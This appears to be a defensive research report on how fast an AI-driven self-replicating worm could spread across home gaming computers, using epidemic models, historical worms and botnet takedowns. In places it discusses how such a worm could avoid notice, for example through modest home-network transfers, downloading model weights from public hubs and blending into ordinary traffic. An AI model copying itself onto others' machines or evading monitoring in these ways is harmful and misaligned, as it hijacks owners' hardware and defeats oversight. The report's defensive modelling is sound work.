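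The size of the model is another obstacle, because many home connections send data much more slowly than they receive it. At 20 megabits a second, uploading 13.5 gigabytes to the next victim takes 90 minutes, and the 4.5-gigabyte model would take half an hour. In Air and colleagues' chain of rented servers, an entire step, including the break-in, took about 54 minutes on average. A worm that downloaded the weights from a public hub would avoid the slow upload.

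Experts interviewed by Live Science thought that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. A 13.5-gigabyte transfer on a home network would be less likely to stand out, because it is smaller than many game downloads and few households monitor their network traffic. A long upload is more unusual than a long download, so an internet provider would be more likely to notice it than the owner would.

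Owners might also notice that the graphics card gets hot and its fans get louder under heavy load, or that games run badly or fail to start because the model has taken the card's memory. Gamers are more likely than most people to care and look for the cause, but owners do not always look. Malware that mines cryptocurrency gives some idea of how long an infection can last.

### What mining malware shows

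Cryptocurrency mining means doing calculations in return for newly issued coins. Criminals have infected other people's computers to mine for years, which makes mining malware the nearest precedent for stealing computing power to run a model. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (2019) identified 1.2 million mining programs among 4.4 million malware samples. It linked them to earnings of about 741,000 units of the cryptocurrency Monero, an average of 13,700 a month over about four and a half years.

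Each of the 1.2 million samples is a distinct malicious file that may have infected anywhere from no computers to thousands, so the number of samples does not show how many computers were infected. Most of this mining probably ran on ordinary processors, which can mine Monero, rather than on graphics cards. *Malicious cryptocurrency miners* (Konoth, van Wegberg and colleagues, 2019) studied the main families of mining malware active between 2014 and 2017. It attributes the revival of such malware partly to new currencies that ordinary processors could still mine, and reports that profits sometimes reached millions.

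Some malware mines cryptocurrency on graphics cards. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) describes it as a recently emerged threat and notes that it has spread through modified software, including Nvidia drivers. There appears to be no published count of the home graphics cards it has hijacked, but that does not mean the number is small. Criminals could earn money without graphics cards, so their preference for ordinary processors does not show that the cards are hard to reach.

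The earnings suggest that many victims failed to notice or remove a program that kept their computers working hard, so defenders should not count on owners to report heat and noise. Mining is otherwise much easier to run on a hijacked computer than an AI worm, because a mining program is small, does not need to receive connections from other victims, and loses little when the owner turns the computer off. Even a good count of hijacked mining cards would therefore probably overstate how many could sustain a worm with a 13.5-gigabyte model, unless the worm could enter many computers that earlier malware could not by trying different attacks on each one.

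## How fast would such a worm spread?

Such a worm would probably spread much more slowly than the best-known worms of the early 2000s. Early in its spread, Slammer, the fastest of them, doubled the number of infected machines in seconds. Judging by the few figures available, an AI worm would take days. If the number doubled every three days, a worm that started on a single computer would need about two months to infect a million. This is a rough estimate, because the only measured growth curve for an AI worm comes from a laboratory network of 33 machines.

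### The growth equation

The basic model of worm growth comes from the study of epidemics. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) applied it to Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. The model uses a, the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and K, the number of machines that each infected machine infects per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine it finds is still clean.

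Suppose there are N vulnerable machines, so the number with the worm is Na. In a short time dt, each of these finds K dt vulnerable machines. A share a of those already have the worm, so only K(1 − a) dt of them are new infections. Multiplying by the number of infected machines gives the total increase:

N da = Na × K(1 − a) dt.

Dividing both sides by N dt gives the growth equation:

da/dt = K a (1 − a).

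At first, a is close to zero and 1 − a is close to 1, so the growth rate is nearly Ka. The more machines the worm has, the faster it gains new ones. This is exponential growth, in which the number of infected machines multiplies by e^(Kt) over t hours. It doubles when e^(Kt) reaches 2, so

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ K ≈ 0.69 ÷ K.

If each infected machine infects one more per hour, the number of infected machines doubles in about 42 minutes. Doubling takes less than an hour because newly infected machines start infecting others straight away.

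Later, the factor 1 − a slows the growth. Once half the vulnerable machines have the worm, half of those it finds are already infected, and at 90 percent, nine in ten are. The resulting S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, flattens late. A worm that starts on one of two million vulnerable machines reaches half of them after about 21 doubling times, only one more than if its growth had stayed exponential. Getting from half to 99 percent takes almost seven more.

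Staniford and colleagues kept the equation simple by assuming that the number of vulnerable machines is fixed, that K is the same for every infected machine, that the worm picks targets at random, and that nobody cleans an infected machine. These assumptions were good enough for the first hours of Code Red, but each is doubtful for an AI worm.

### Code Red, Slammer and Witty

Code Red tried internet addresses at random and attacked any vulnerable web server it found. Staniford and colleagues fitted the equation to the number of attacks arriving at one organisation on 19 July 2001 and got a K of about 1.8 per hour. Under the model, infections should come fastest when half the vulnerable machines are infected, at a rate of NK ÷ 4. If N is the 359,000 machines that Code Red infected that day, the peak rate is about 2,700 a minute. *Code-Red*, a 2002 case study that tracked the worm across the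 internet, found a peak of over 2,000 a minute, so the simple model comes fairly close.

When Code Red became active again on 1 August, K was only about 0.7. The worm's code had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues concluded that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in the 11 days between outbreaks. When a worm searches at random, patching some machines also slows its spread to the others, because each infected machine has to search longer for its next victim.

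The Slammer worm attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, versus about every 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total. It was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single network packet. It sent packets as fast as the victim's connection allowed, whereas Code Red had to wait for an answer from each address it tried. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could.

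These published doubling times are probably somewhat too long. Moore and colleagues also give Slammer's K as 7 per minute, and 60 seconds divided by 7 is about 8.5 seconds. They seem to have left out the factor of ln 2, which would shorten the doubling time to about 6 seconds. The figure for Code Red may have the same problem, since a K of 1.8 per hour implies a doubling time of 23 minutes. The published figures are still accurate enough to compare with a worm that takes days.

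The Witty worm of March 2004 shows that a worm can spread quickly even when it has few possible victims. It attacked security products from a single company, and only about 12,000 computers were vulnerable. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) found that it infected most of them in about 45 minutes. The paper gives no doubling time, but the growth equation implies one of roughly four minutes.

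Witty was running on 110 machines after ten seconds, far more than the equation predicts for one copy searching at random. Shannon and Moore concluded that whoever released it had either prepared a list of vulnerable machines or already controlled some. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) disputes the idea of a prepared list and notes that most early victims were in a block of addresses assigned to a US Army base. Whatever the explanation, Witty skipped almost seven doublings, so an estimate that starts from one machine can overstate how much time defenders have.

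### Why real outbreaks slow down sooner

Code Red's attacks declined during its last few hours on 19 July, before its programmed stop at midnight. The simple model can't explain this decline, because in it the number of infected machines can only rise. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) explains it by adding two factors to the model.

People slow a worm's spread by cleaning or disconnecting infected machines and by patching machines it has not reached yet. More than 150,000 of the roughly 350,000 machines that Code Red infected in one day had stopped attacking before midnight. Congestion also slows a worm. Code Red sent so many packets to random addresses that some routers ran out of memory and restarted, which slowed its search for new machines.

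Write I for the number of machines that are currently spreading the worm, R for the number that people have cleaned or cut off, and Q for the number that people have protected before the worm arrived. The number still susceptible is then N − I − R − Q, and the two-factor model is

dI/dt = β(t) × (N − I − R − Q) × I − dR/dt.

Here β(t) is the infection rate, which is constant at K ÷ N in the simple model. Zou and colleagues multiply its starting value by (1 − I/N)³, so it falls as the worm spreads. When a fifth of all machines are spreading the worm, the infection rate is roughly half its starting value. They also assume that people patch faster as the total number of infections rises, because more of them have heard about the worm.

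This model reproduces both the rise and the decline of Code Red's attacks. With it, Zou and colleagues estimate that the worm had infected about 60 percent of the vulnerable servers online by 19:00 UTC, whereas Staniford and colleagues had concluded that it had infected almost all of them. Zou and colleagues warn that the simple model will always overestimate a worm's spread.

The two-factor model's better fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zou and colleagues chose its parameters to match the outbreak, and a model with more parameters is easier to fit. They acknowledge that they could not work out the values in advance. Still, the simple model cannot produce a decline, and there is independent evidence that people were cleaning machines and that routers were failing. The two-factor model explains what happened to Code Red well, but it cannot predict how quickly people would respond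 to a different worm.

The structure of the network can also slow a worm. The viruses of the early 1990s spread mainly on shared floppy disks, so an infected computer could reach only the computers of people who exchanged disks with its owner. From 1991, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White at IBM adapted epidemic models to such networks, including grids and tree-like hierarchies. On a grid where each machine can infect only its neighbours, the machines in the middle of an outbreak soon have no uninfected neighbours, and only those at the edge add new infections. Growth is therefore much slower than exponential. *Computers and epidemiology* (Kephart, White and Chess, 1993) reports that even successful viruses spread far more slowly than the exponential rate some people had claimed. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), which analysed incidents in a large group of PCs, attributes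 the slow spread to this kind of local exchange.

Zou and colleagues considered such models out of date for Code Red, which could attack any address on the internet directly. Home gaming computers partly return to the older situation, because a router separates each household from the rest of the internet. A worm that got into one home might quickly infect the other computers there but then have difficulty reaching the next home, so its growth could be well below exponential even if it was good at breaking into computers.

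### What the AI experiments say about speed

The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its 33-machine network, a little over three machines a day. Guan and colleagues describe its growth as roughly linear at first, then slower as it ran out of machines and was left with the hardest ones. The worm doubled about four times in those five days, or once every 30 hours on average, but that average is misleading because each doubling takes twice as long as the one before when growth is linear.

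Guan and colleagues do not explain why growth was linear at the start, when most of the network was still uninfected. One likely reason is that all copies of the worm shared a fixed pool of graphics cards, so extra copies may have had to wait for one another. The first version of Code Red spread linearly for a comparable reason. A bug made every copy try the same sequence of addresses, so extra copies found almost nothing new. A worm that ran its model on victims' graphics cards would gain capacity with each suitable card it captured, so its growth could be exponential. The Toronto runs cannot show whether that would happen or how fast the worm would spread.

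Guan and colleagues attribute the worm's slow pace to the hundreds of model requests each target required. At least while models remain this slow, an AI worm would spend most of its time waiting for its model to produce text. The Slammer worm, by contrast, was limited by the speed of its victims' internet connections.

Zhou and Freeman also expect an AI worm to spread slowly, "with a doubling time of days". Their forecast is for cheap household devices such as television boxes, which run a model far more slowly than a gaming card does. A worm on gaming computers could therefore spread faster if it could reach them as easily.

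Air and colleagues' chain of four servers was much faster, at about 54 minutes per step. If every copy had made another every 54 minutes, the number of copies would have passed a million in about 18 hours. But the researchers had supplied the targets, and most such chains would break early. The Decoder reports that the researchers also built a public simulator, which extrapolates from the measured results by assuming that agents would be just as effective in the real world. Its results are best read as an upper limit on speed, because that assumption leaves out the search for targets.

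As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study that fits an epidemic model to AI-driven malware. The closest is *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI, which estimates risk and economic damage instead of speed. It is mainly about people using AI to develop powerful exploits for widely used software, and it identifies such exploits as the main bottleneck. A worm built around one would not have to reason about each target, so it could spread as fast as Code Red or Slammer, and the slow estimates for AI worms would not apply.

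### From one machine to a million

Doubling 20 times turns one infected machine into 1,048,576. The table shows how long this would take at different speeds. The last three rows illustrate what "days" could mean for an AI worm.

| Worm | Doubling time | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 2 minutes 50 seconds |
| Witty | About 4 minutes | About 80 minutes |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 12 hours 20 minutes |
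| AI worm, faster case | 1 day | 20 days |
| AI worm, middle case | 3 days | 60 days |
| AI worm, slower case | 7 days | 140 days |

None of the three historical worms infected a million machines, because each ran out of vulnerable targets or stopped spreading first. An AI worm could infect a million only if it could reach well over a million suitable computers, and nobody knows how many it could reach.

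The worm would be small for most of the time it spreads. In the middle case, it would have about 1,000 machines after 30 days, about 10,000 after 40 and about a million after 60, with half of the million added in the last three days. Defenders who noticed it after a month would still have a manageable number of computers to deal with.

### How far the equation can be trusted

The 60-day figure depends entirely on K, which nobody has measured for an AI worm outside a laboratory. If only computers with a suitable graphics card can run the model and attack others, K is the number of attacks each such computer completes in a day, multiplied by the share of attacks that succeed and by the share of victims that also have a suitable card.

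The doubling time depends heavily on these parts, as an example with made-up numbers shows. If each computer completes four attacks a day, one in four succeeds, and every victim has a suitable card, K is 1 per day and the doubling time is about 17 hours. If only one in four victims has a suitable card, the doubling time rises to 2.8 days. If it is also true that only one attack in 40 succeeds because most computers are well protected, the doubling time rises to 28 days, and reaching a million infections would take about a year and a half.

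The Toronto experiment provides little evidence of how common vulnerable computers or graphics cards are in real networks, because the researchers made every machine vulnerable and decided how many counted as having a graphics card. They ran the same network 15 times, which made the results more reliable for that network but provided no evidence of how common vulnerable computers are elsewhere.

Chance also matters more when the numbers are small. Zou and colleagues simulated Code Red 100 times among a million machines, and the runs never differed by more than 0.227 percent of the population, because chance averages out over so many infections. The Toronto runs infected an average of 20.4 machines, with a spread of 3.2 either way. A real AI worm would also start small, so a few early failures could delay it by weeks, or end it if the first machines were switched off for good.

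The number of vulnerable machines is also unlikely to stay fixed. Slammer finished in minutes, too quickly for the number to change much. Over 60 days, owners would install updates and replace computers, while researchers would publish new flaws that an AI worm could learn to exploit. The Toronto worm's success against flaws disclosed after its model was trained suggests that new flaws could add substantially to the number of vulnerable machines. Computers also don't divide neatly into vulnerable and safe ones, because a worm that can try several approaches may eventually get into a machine that resisted it at first. An AI worm would probably infect the easiest machines first, so K would fall as it spread, but its growth might never flatten out completely as the logistic curve does.

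Faster models would shorten all these times, and Guan and colleagues expect defenders to have less time as hardware and models improve. If reasoning accounts for nearly all the time an attack takes, a model twice as fast would cut the middle case from 60 days to 30. Upload speed limits how fast the worm can spread, unless new victims download the model from a public hub. A 13.5-gigabyte model is about 36 million times the size of Slammer. At 20 megabits a second, a home computer could upload at most 16 copies a day, so the number of infected machines could not double in much less than an hour.

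The two factors that slowed Code Red would affect an AI worm differently. A slow worm is unlikely to overload the internet's routers, but it could run short of reasoning capacity if many infected machines depended on a few graphics cards, or if owners were using their cards for games. People would also have far more time to respond. It took about 14 hours for more than 150,000 of Code Red's victims to stop attacking, which was more than 20 times the worm's doubling time. For a worm that doubles every three days, 14 hours is about a fifth of the doubling time.

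However, people responded to Code Red quickly because hundreds of thousands of machines were attacking at once. In the two-factor model, patching speeds up as infections rise, so a worm with only 1,000 victims after a month would provoke little response. Staniford and colleagues warned in 2002 that a slow worm whose traffic resembled normal activity could arguably take over more than 10 million machines. The Toronto prototype did not conceal its activity, and Guan and colleagues identified several patterns in its behaviour that network monitoring could detect. They caution that a future worm might not show these patterns.

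## How quickly would defenders have to block or clean machines?

To stop a worm that doubles every three days, defenders would have to clean or disconnect infected machines within about 4.3 days of infection, on average, or about 21 percent of them every day. People could conceivably work at that speed, whereas machines infected with the Slammer worm would have had to be cleaned or disconnected within about 12 seconds, on average. But the 4.3 days start when a machine is infected, which may be long before anyone notices.

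### The removal threshold

The growth equation in the previous section assumed that nobody cleans an infected machine. To drop that assumption, let r be the removal rate, so that in a short time dt defenders clean or cut off a fraction r dt of the infected machines. K is still the number of machines that each infected machine infects per day at the start, and a is still the infected share of the vulnerable machines. The equation becomes

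da/dt = K a (1 − a) − r a.

When a is close to zero, the right-hand side is roughly (K − r) a, so the infected share grows if K is larger than r and shrinks if it is smaller.

The reproduction number gives the same threshold. At a removal rate of r, a machine stays infected for an average of 1/r days. It infects K others on each of those days, so

reproduction number = K ÷ r,

which is below 1 exactly when r is larger than K. The longest average infection that still stops growth is 1/K. Since K is ln 2 divided by the doubling time, this limit is always about 1.44 times the doubling time.

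For a doubling time of 3 days, K is 0.693 ÷ 3 = 0.231 per day and the limit is 1 ÷ 0.231 = 4.3 days. At that rate, defenders have to block or clean 21 percent of the infected machines each day, since e^(−0.231), or 79 percent, are left after one day.

| Worm | Doubling time | Longest average infection |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 53 minutes |
| AI worm, faster case | 1 day | 1.4 days |
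| AI worm, middle case | 3 days | 4.3 days |
| AI worm, slower case | 7 days | 10 days |

The published values of K for Slammer and Code Red suggest that their published doubling times are too long. If so, the limits fall to about 9 seconds for Slammer and 33 minutes for Code Red. No human response could have met the Slammer limit with either doubling time.

A few machines that stay infected for a long time can greatly raise the average length of an infection. Suppose defenders clean nine in ten machines after one day, but the tenth stays infected for 60 days. The average is then 6.9 days, and a worm that would otherwise double every three days keeps growing, though more slowly.

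Defenders who barely exceed the threshold would also wait a long time for results. At a removal rate of 0.3 per day, slightly above K, the number of infected machines would halve about every ten days, and a million infections would take roughly 200 days to die out. Removing machines at twice the threshold rate would cut that to about 60 days. Defenders would have far less work if they started early, because holding the worm at 1,000 machines means removing more than 200 a day, compared with more than 200,000 a day at a million machines.

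Patching makes the threshold easier to meet. If owners fix half of the vulnerable machines before the worm reaches them, K halves and the limit in the middle case doubles to 8.7 days. It would help even more if the worm grew linearly, as the Toronto worm did. At the Toronto worm's early pace of about three machines a day, cleaning each machine after ten days would hold the number infected at about 30.

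### When cleaned machines catch the worm again

Removing the malware does not fix the weakness that let it in. Guan and colleagues expect that surviving copies of their worm could retake cleaned machines. The equation above covers this case because it returns cleaned machines to the vulnerable group. Epidemiologists call this the SIS model, for susceptible, infected, susceptible. *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) introduces it using the example of flu, which gives no long-lasting immunity, and notes that it applies equally well to computer viruses.

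If r is smaller than K, the infected share rises until new infections and removals balance. Setting da/dt to zero gives K(1 − a) = r, so

steady infected share = 1 − r ÷ K.

If defenders clean each machine after an average of ten days, r is 0.1 per day, and the steady share for the worm that doubles every three days is 1 − 0.1 ÷ 0.231, or about 57 percent. With two million vulnerable computers, about 1.1 million would be infected at any time, even with defenders cleaning more than 110,000 a day. If defenders took five days instead of ten, the share would fall to 13 percent.

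If defenders also fixed the weakness on each machine they cleaned, the worm would eventually run out of victims. At ten days per machine, this would not contain the outbreak, because about 86 percent of the vulnerable computers would still catch the worm at some point under the standard epidemic model for this case.

*AgentWorm* (2026) applies the SIS model to attacks that spread from one AI agent to another, not to malware that takes over computers. It assumes that people clear 5 percent of infections in each round of interaction. The reproduction number is then between 21 and 32, which implies that infections would level off at 95 to 97 percent of agents. In the same model, stopping the spread would require clearing roughly two thirds to four fifths of infections every round. *AgentWorm* concludes that more frequent cleaning cannot contain such an attack by itself. This conclusion depends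 on how fast the simulated attack spreads, and would not hold for a worm slow enough for cleaners to keep up with.

The formula assumes that every machine is equally likely to contact every other, which isn't true of real networks. Wong and Tai (2026), in *Targeted Quarantine Strategies Mitigate SIS-model Cyber Epidemics on Complex Networks*, simulated networks in which a few machines have very many connections. At each time step in their basic scenario, the worm had a 15 percent chance of crossing each connection to a clean machine, and an infected machine had a 3 percent chance of recovering. With those rates, the formula gives an infection level of 80 percent, but the simulated level settled at about 95 percent. This is probably because most machines have several connections, so K has to count all of a machine's contacts.

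In these simulations, isolating a small fraction of the best-connected machines delayed large outbreaks and lowered the level at which infections settled. For an AI worm, the closest equivalent to those machines might be computers with graphics cards that run the model for weaker devices. Cutting off one of these computers could leave several devices without a model, at least until they found another computer to run it.

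Wong and Tai also simulated malware that adapts, and it infected nearly every machine. This is weak evidence about AI worms, because they programmed the simulation to raise the infection rate and lower the recovery rate at every step once half the machines were infected.

*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* found that if a network has enough very well-connected machines, an infection can persist however low the infection rate is, so the threshold disappears. But the share of machines that stay infected becomes extremely small as that rate falls, so defenders could still limit the damage. The threshold remains where the number of connections per machine is limited, as it probably is for home computers behind routers.

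### Blocking addresses and filtering content

Defenders can stop an infected machine from infecting others by blocking its traffic, which is much quicker than cleaning it. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) used simulations to find how fast an automatic blocking system would have to be to stop a worm like Code Red. Their model placed 360,000 vulnerable machines among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses and had each infected machine try ten random addresses a second. They ran each set-up at least 100 times. They counted a defence as completely effective if, with 95 percent certainty, no more than 1 percent of the vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours.

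The simulation compared two methods. In address blocking, the system circulates the address of each infected machine, and participating machines then ignore traffic from it. In content filtering, the system circulates a signature, a pattern that identifies the worm's traffic, and participating machines drop any message that contains it. In the first tests, every machine on the simulated internet took part.

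Address blocking contained the simulated worm only if the system reacted within 20 minutes of each infection. About one in 12,000 addresses belonged to a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine trying ten addresses a second needed about 20 minutes to find one. Blocking each infected machine sooner than that met the removal threshold, because the average machine then infected fewer than one other. With any slower reaction, the worm would eventually infect every vulnerable machine. The limit is shorter than the 53 minutes in the table because the simulated worm spread faster than Code Red's published doubling time implies.

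With content filtering, defenders had two hours to respond, six times as long as with address blocking. A single signature stops all copies of the worm at once, whereas address blocking has to start again with every new victim. Containment can therefore still work after the worm has spread freely for a while, as long as the signature arrives before the outbreak is large.

The same simulation can be scaled to a slower worm. If 20 minutes in the simulation corresponds to 4.3 days for an AI worm that doubles every three days, two hours corresponds to about 26 days. Defenders would then have about 26 days to find and distribute a signature, if one existed.

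That condition is doubtful for a worm that writes new attacks as it spreads. Moore and colleagues note in a footnote that if a worm's content keeps changing, defenders might need a separate signature for every infected machine, and filtering would then work no better than address blocking. In the worst case, the 26 days would fall back to 4.3, and defenders would have to find each infected machine individually.

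An AI worm need not be that extreme, because only part of what it sends is new each time. The Toronto prototype composed a different attack for each target but installed much the same software everywhere. Guan and colleagues found detectable patterns, including regular calls back over unusual network ports, login keys added automatically to captured machines, and the same stolen passwords tried on one machine after another. A filter for these patterns could still cover many machines at once, but its operators would have to keep revising it as worms' behaviour changed.

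### How many networks would have to take part

Universal participation is unrealistic, so Moore and colleagues repeated the simulation on a map of the internet's 11,582 separately run networks as of July 2001. They kept content filtering and the two-hour reaction time. When three quarters of the networks filtered traffic at their customers' connections to the internet, the worm still reached more than 25 percent of vulnerable machines. Filtering by the 20 best-connected internet providers limited the worm to a minority of vulnerable machines, and adding the next 20 kept it below 5 percent. Large providers matter because they carry other networks' traffic. The top ten were on almost 90 percent of the routes between vulnerable machines.

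A fast worm could spread through the few routes left unfiltered. Filters at the top 100 providers covered 99.7 percent of the routes between networks, but a worm making 100 tries a second, ten times Code Red's rate, still infected at least 18 percent of vulnerable machines, however quickly the providers reacted.

Incomplete filtering would work much better against a slow worm than a fast one, because the worm would also spread slowly over the routes left open. In 2001, the top 20 providers covered 95 percent of the routes between vulnerable machines. If they recognised and blocked everything the worm sent, its infection rate would fall to a twentieth of its original level, and a doubling time of three days would become 60. The time limit for cleaning machines would rise from 4.3 days to about 87. This is a best case because it assumes perfect filtering and a worm that picks its targets at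 random. Providers also cannot filter traffic between two computers in the same home, and the internet's layout has changed since 2001.

Moore and colleagues concentrated on blocking because they thought cleaning and patching were far too slow to affect an active worm. After Code Red, most owners took 16 days to fix the flaw, and thousands still had not done so after six weeks. Patching at that speed could not have met a limit of under an hour. It would also miss a limit of 4.3 days, but only by a factor of about four, and faster patching or partial blocking might close that gap.

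### Limiting new connections

Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* proposed another defence, which is to limit how often a computer may connect to machines that are new to it. An infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as possible, as fast as possible, whereas a healthy computer makes fewer connections, many of them to machines it has contacted recently. The limit therefore requires no signature or list of infected machines.

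Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a virus throttle that remembers the five most recent destinations and lets connections to them through at once. Connections to other destinations wait in a queue, and the throttle releases one destination a second. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all further connection attempts. It stopped Nimda, a fast worm from 2001, in 0.25 seconds and Slammer in 0.02 seconds.

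*Virus Throttling* (Williamson, Twycross and colleagues, 2003) also reports a test of the throttle on a harmless worm. When the worm attempted two new connections a second, the queue took 106 seconds to fill, and 104 connections got through before then. The throttle barely affected ordinary use. Over two months, three users made more than 80,000 connections. Of these, 98 percent went through without delay, and the longest delay was five seconds.

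A throttle protects other people's computers, not the one it runs on, so its value depends on how many people install it. In a test network of 16 machines without throttles, the Nimda worm infected every machine in about 20 minutes. Throttles on half the machines hardly slowed it, while throttles on three quarters slowed it by a factor of about three. It did not spread when every machine had one. Williamson and Leveille modelled whole outbreaks, including the distribution of antivirus signatures, in *An epidemiological model of virus spread and cleanup*. Their results suggested that throttles would greatly reduce the impact if at least 50 to 60 percent of machines had them.

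All of this depends on the worm spreading quickly. A machine that makes no more than one new connection a second never builds up a queue, so the throttle neither slows it nor raises an alarm. Williamson, Twycross and colleagues acknowledged that slow viruses would get through, but thought other defences could deal with them. That was reasonable in 2003, because a slow virus left defenders time to write and distribute a signature. The argument is weaker for a worm that may not have a stable signature.

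A throttle of one new connection a second still permits 86,400 a day. It might catch an AI worm that was searching quickly for targets, but would do little once the worm was attacking a particular one. The throttle would be safer in a home router than on the computer, where malware could switch it off.

### What slowness buys

Earlier research on computer viruses found that limited defences could work as long as the infection rate stayed below a critical threshold. Moore and colleagues set most of that work aside because worms had become many orders of magnitude faster than those viruses, while cleaning had not sped up. Those thresholds would matter again for a worm that doubled every few days. Analysts would have time to study a sample, software makers to test a patch before releasing it, and internet providers to contact customers. Guan and colleagues advise organisations to compare how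 long a worm takes to spread with how long they need to check and install a patch.

Finding the infected machines could use up much of that time. If it takes an average of three days to notice an infection, only 1.3 of the 4.3 days remain for cleaning or blocking. Code Red and Slammer were easy to notice because their victims contacted many random addresses, including unused ones that defenders were watching. A computer that makes a few unusual connections an hour looks much more like a computer in normal use. Moore and colleagues warned that worms which blend into ordinary traffic might defeat most practical methods of detection and response.

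Disconnecting infected computers quickly cannot make up for the ones defenders miss. If defenders disconnected half of the infected computers the moment the worm arrived but never noticed the other half, the undetected half would go on infecting others, and the number of infected computers would still double every six days.

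## What did sinkholes and server seizures achieve against past botnets?

Sinkholes and server seizures have cut criminals off from botnets of more than a million machines, but they have seldom removed the malware from those machines. They have stopped a botnet from growing only when it needed its servers to grow. An AI worm that runs its own model might be able to grow without servers. Seizures would still hurt a criminal trying to make money from the worm, but they probably would not contain it.

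### How a sinkhole works

A sinkhole gets infected computers to contact defenders, who would miss many of them by searching one at a time. This is possible because much malware finds its operator's server through a domain name, such as example.com. An infected computer regularly looks up the name in the domain name system, the internet's directory, and connects to the address it gets back.

Defenders learn the domain name by studying a sample of the malware. If nobody owns the name, they register it. Otherwise they ask a court, or the organisation that manages such names, to transfer it. They then change the directory entry to point to their own server, so the infected computers connect there and receive no instructions.

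The server records the internet address of each computer that connects, so the defenders can estimate the size of the botnet and warn the victims. They usually need internet providers to pass on the warnings, because only the provider knows which customer was using an address. Staatsanwaltschaft Verden, a German prosecutors' office, describes a case in which about 20 botnets shared the same infrastructure. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, sent internet providers the details of infected systems, and the providers warned their customers.

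A sinkhole's count of infected computers is approximate, because several computers in a home can share one address and one computer can have several addresses over a few weeks. Sinkholing also leaves the malware on every machine, so if the defenders let their domain registration lapse, the operator can register the domain and take the botnet back.

### Names that change every day

Some operators stopped relying on a few fixed domain names. Instead, every infected computer uses the same formula to calculate a new list of names each day. The operator can calculate the list too, and has to register only one of the names to reach the botnet. But defenders can extract the formula from the malware, work out the lists for the coming weeks, and register or block every name first.

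This defence lasts only as long as someone pays for it. In late 2008 a spam botnet called Srizbi lost its control servers, and the security company FireEye began registering the domain names that the infected computers would try next. FireEye kept the operators out for about two weeks. It could not afford to continue, and the operators regained control, according to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security of a much larger attempt at the same defence.

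### Conficker: control without a cure

Conficker, a worm that exploited a flaw in Windows, appeared on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch. By one estimate, 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Over 15 hours, the number of infected computers trying to break into a monitoring station run by the research institute SRI rose from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000 an hour, which implies a doubling time of under three hours. Nearly all experts put the worm's peak size above five million computers, and estimates went as high as 15 million.

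Conficker's first version generated 250 domain names a day under five top-level domains (endings such as .com and .org). A second version, released in late December, used eight top-level domains. At first, researchers registered the names by hand and paid for them. In late January 2009, Microsoft asked the company that ran .biz for help, and ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, agreed to waive its fees, which nobody had asked it to do before. In early February, staff from Microsoft, ICANN and the registries (the organisations that run top-level domains) met researchers and an FBI agent at a conference in Atlanta. They formed the core of the Conficker Working Group.

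When the group announced itself on 12 February, it had already registered every domain name for the next ten days. It directed the names to six sinkholes and stored the data at Georgia Tech, which the competing companies accepted as neutral ground. The Chinese authorities agreed to block the names ending in .cn. Some generated names already belonged to real websites, so members had to check them individually. One belonged to Southwest Airlines, which redirected it to a sinkhole because millions of infected computers were due to try connecting to it on 13 March.

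The worm's author responded with a third major version, Conficker C, which would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, under more than 100 top-level domains, most of which belonged to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the registries to help, and some registries had to consider their own national laws first. The vast majority cooperated. On 1 April the group blocked all the names, and nothing happened.

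The longer list meant far more work for the defenders, but each mistake mattered less. Computers with the earlier versions tried all 250 names, so one missed name could give the author access to every such computer that was online. A computer with Conficker C tried only 500 of the 50,000, so one missed name would give the author access to about one computer in a hundred that day. In March the group failed to register two or three names from the shorter list, mainly through human error, which helped the author upgrade nearly a million computers to Conficker C. Those computers could also pass updates directly to one another without a domain name. A week after 1 April, the author used this to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on them.

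The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Working Group, and nearly all thought they had kept the botnet's author from controlling it. They were judging their own work, and the author apparently stopped trying to send instructions after April 2009, so nobody knows whether the defence would have withstood a more determined opponent. Still, the author lost the use of most of the infected computers, which had the earlier versions.

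Members described the effort to clean the computers as an "absolute failure". A year after the worm appeared, between five and 13 million computers were still infected with its earlier versions, and nobody had publicly identified the author. The group's success depended on free registrations, cooperation from registries in more than 100 countries and volunteers who made almost no mistakes. The names also had to stay blocked for as long as the computers stayed infected. Several members reported burnout, and some national registries later withdrew.

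### Emotet: removal and return

The police operation against Emotet in 2021 went further, because it also removed malware from victims' computers. Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing from bank accounts, and its operators later sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. It reached most victims through email attachments that someone had to open, but it could then spread within a network. The operators ran it through several hundred servers around the world, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). In late January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of the servers and redirected the infected computers to a system run by the police.

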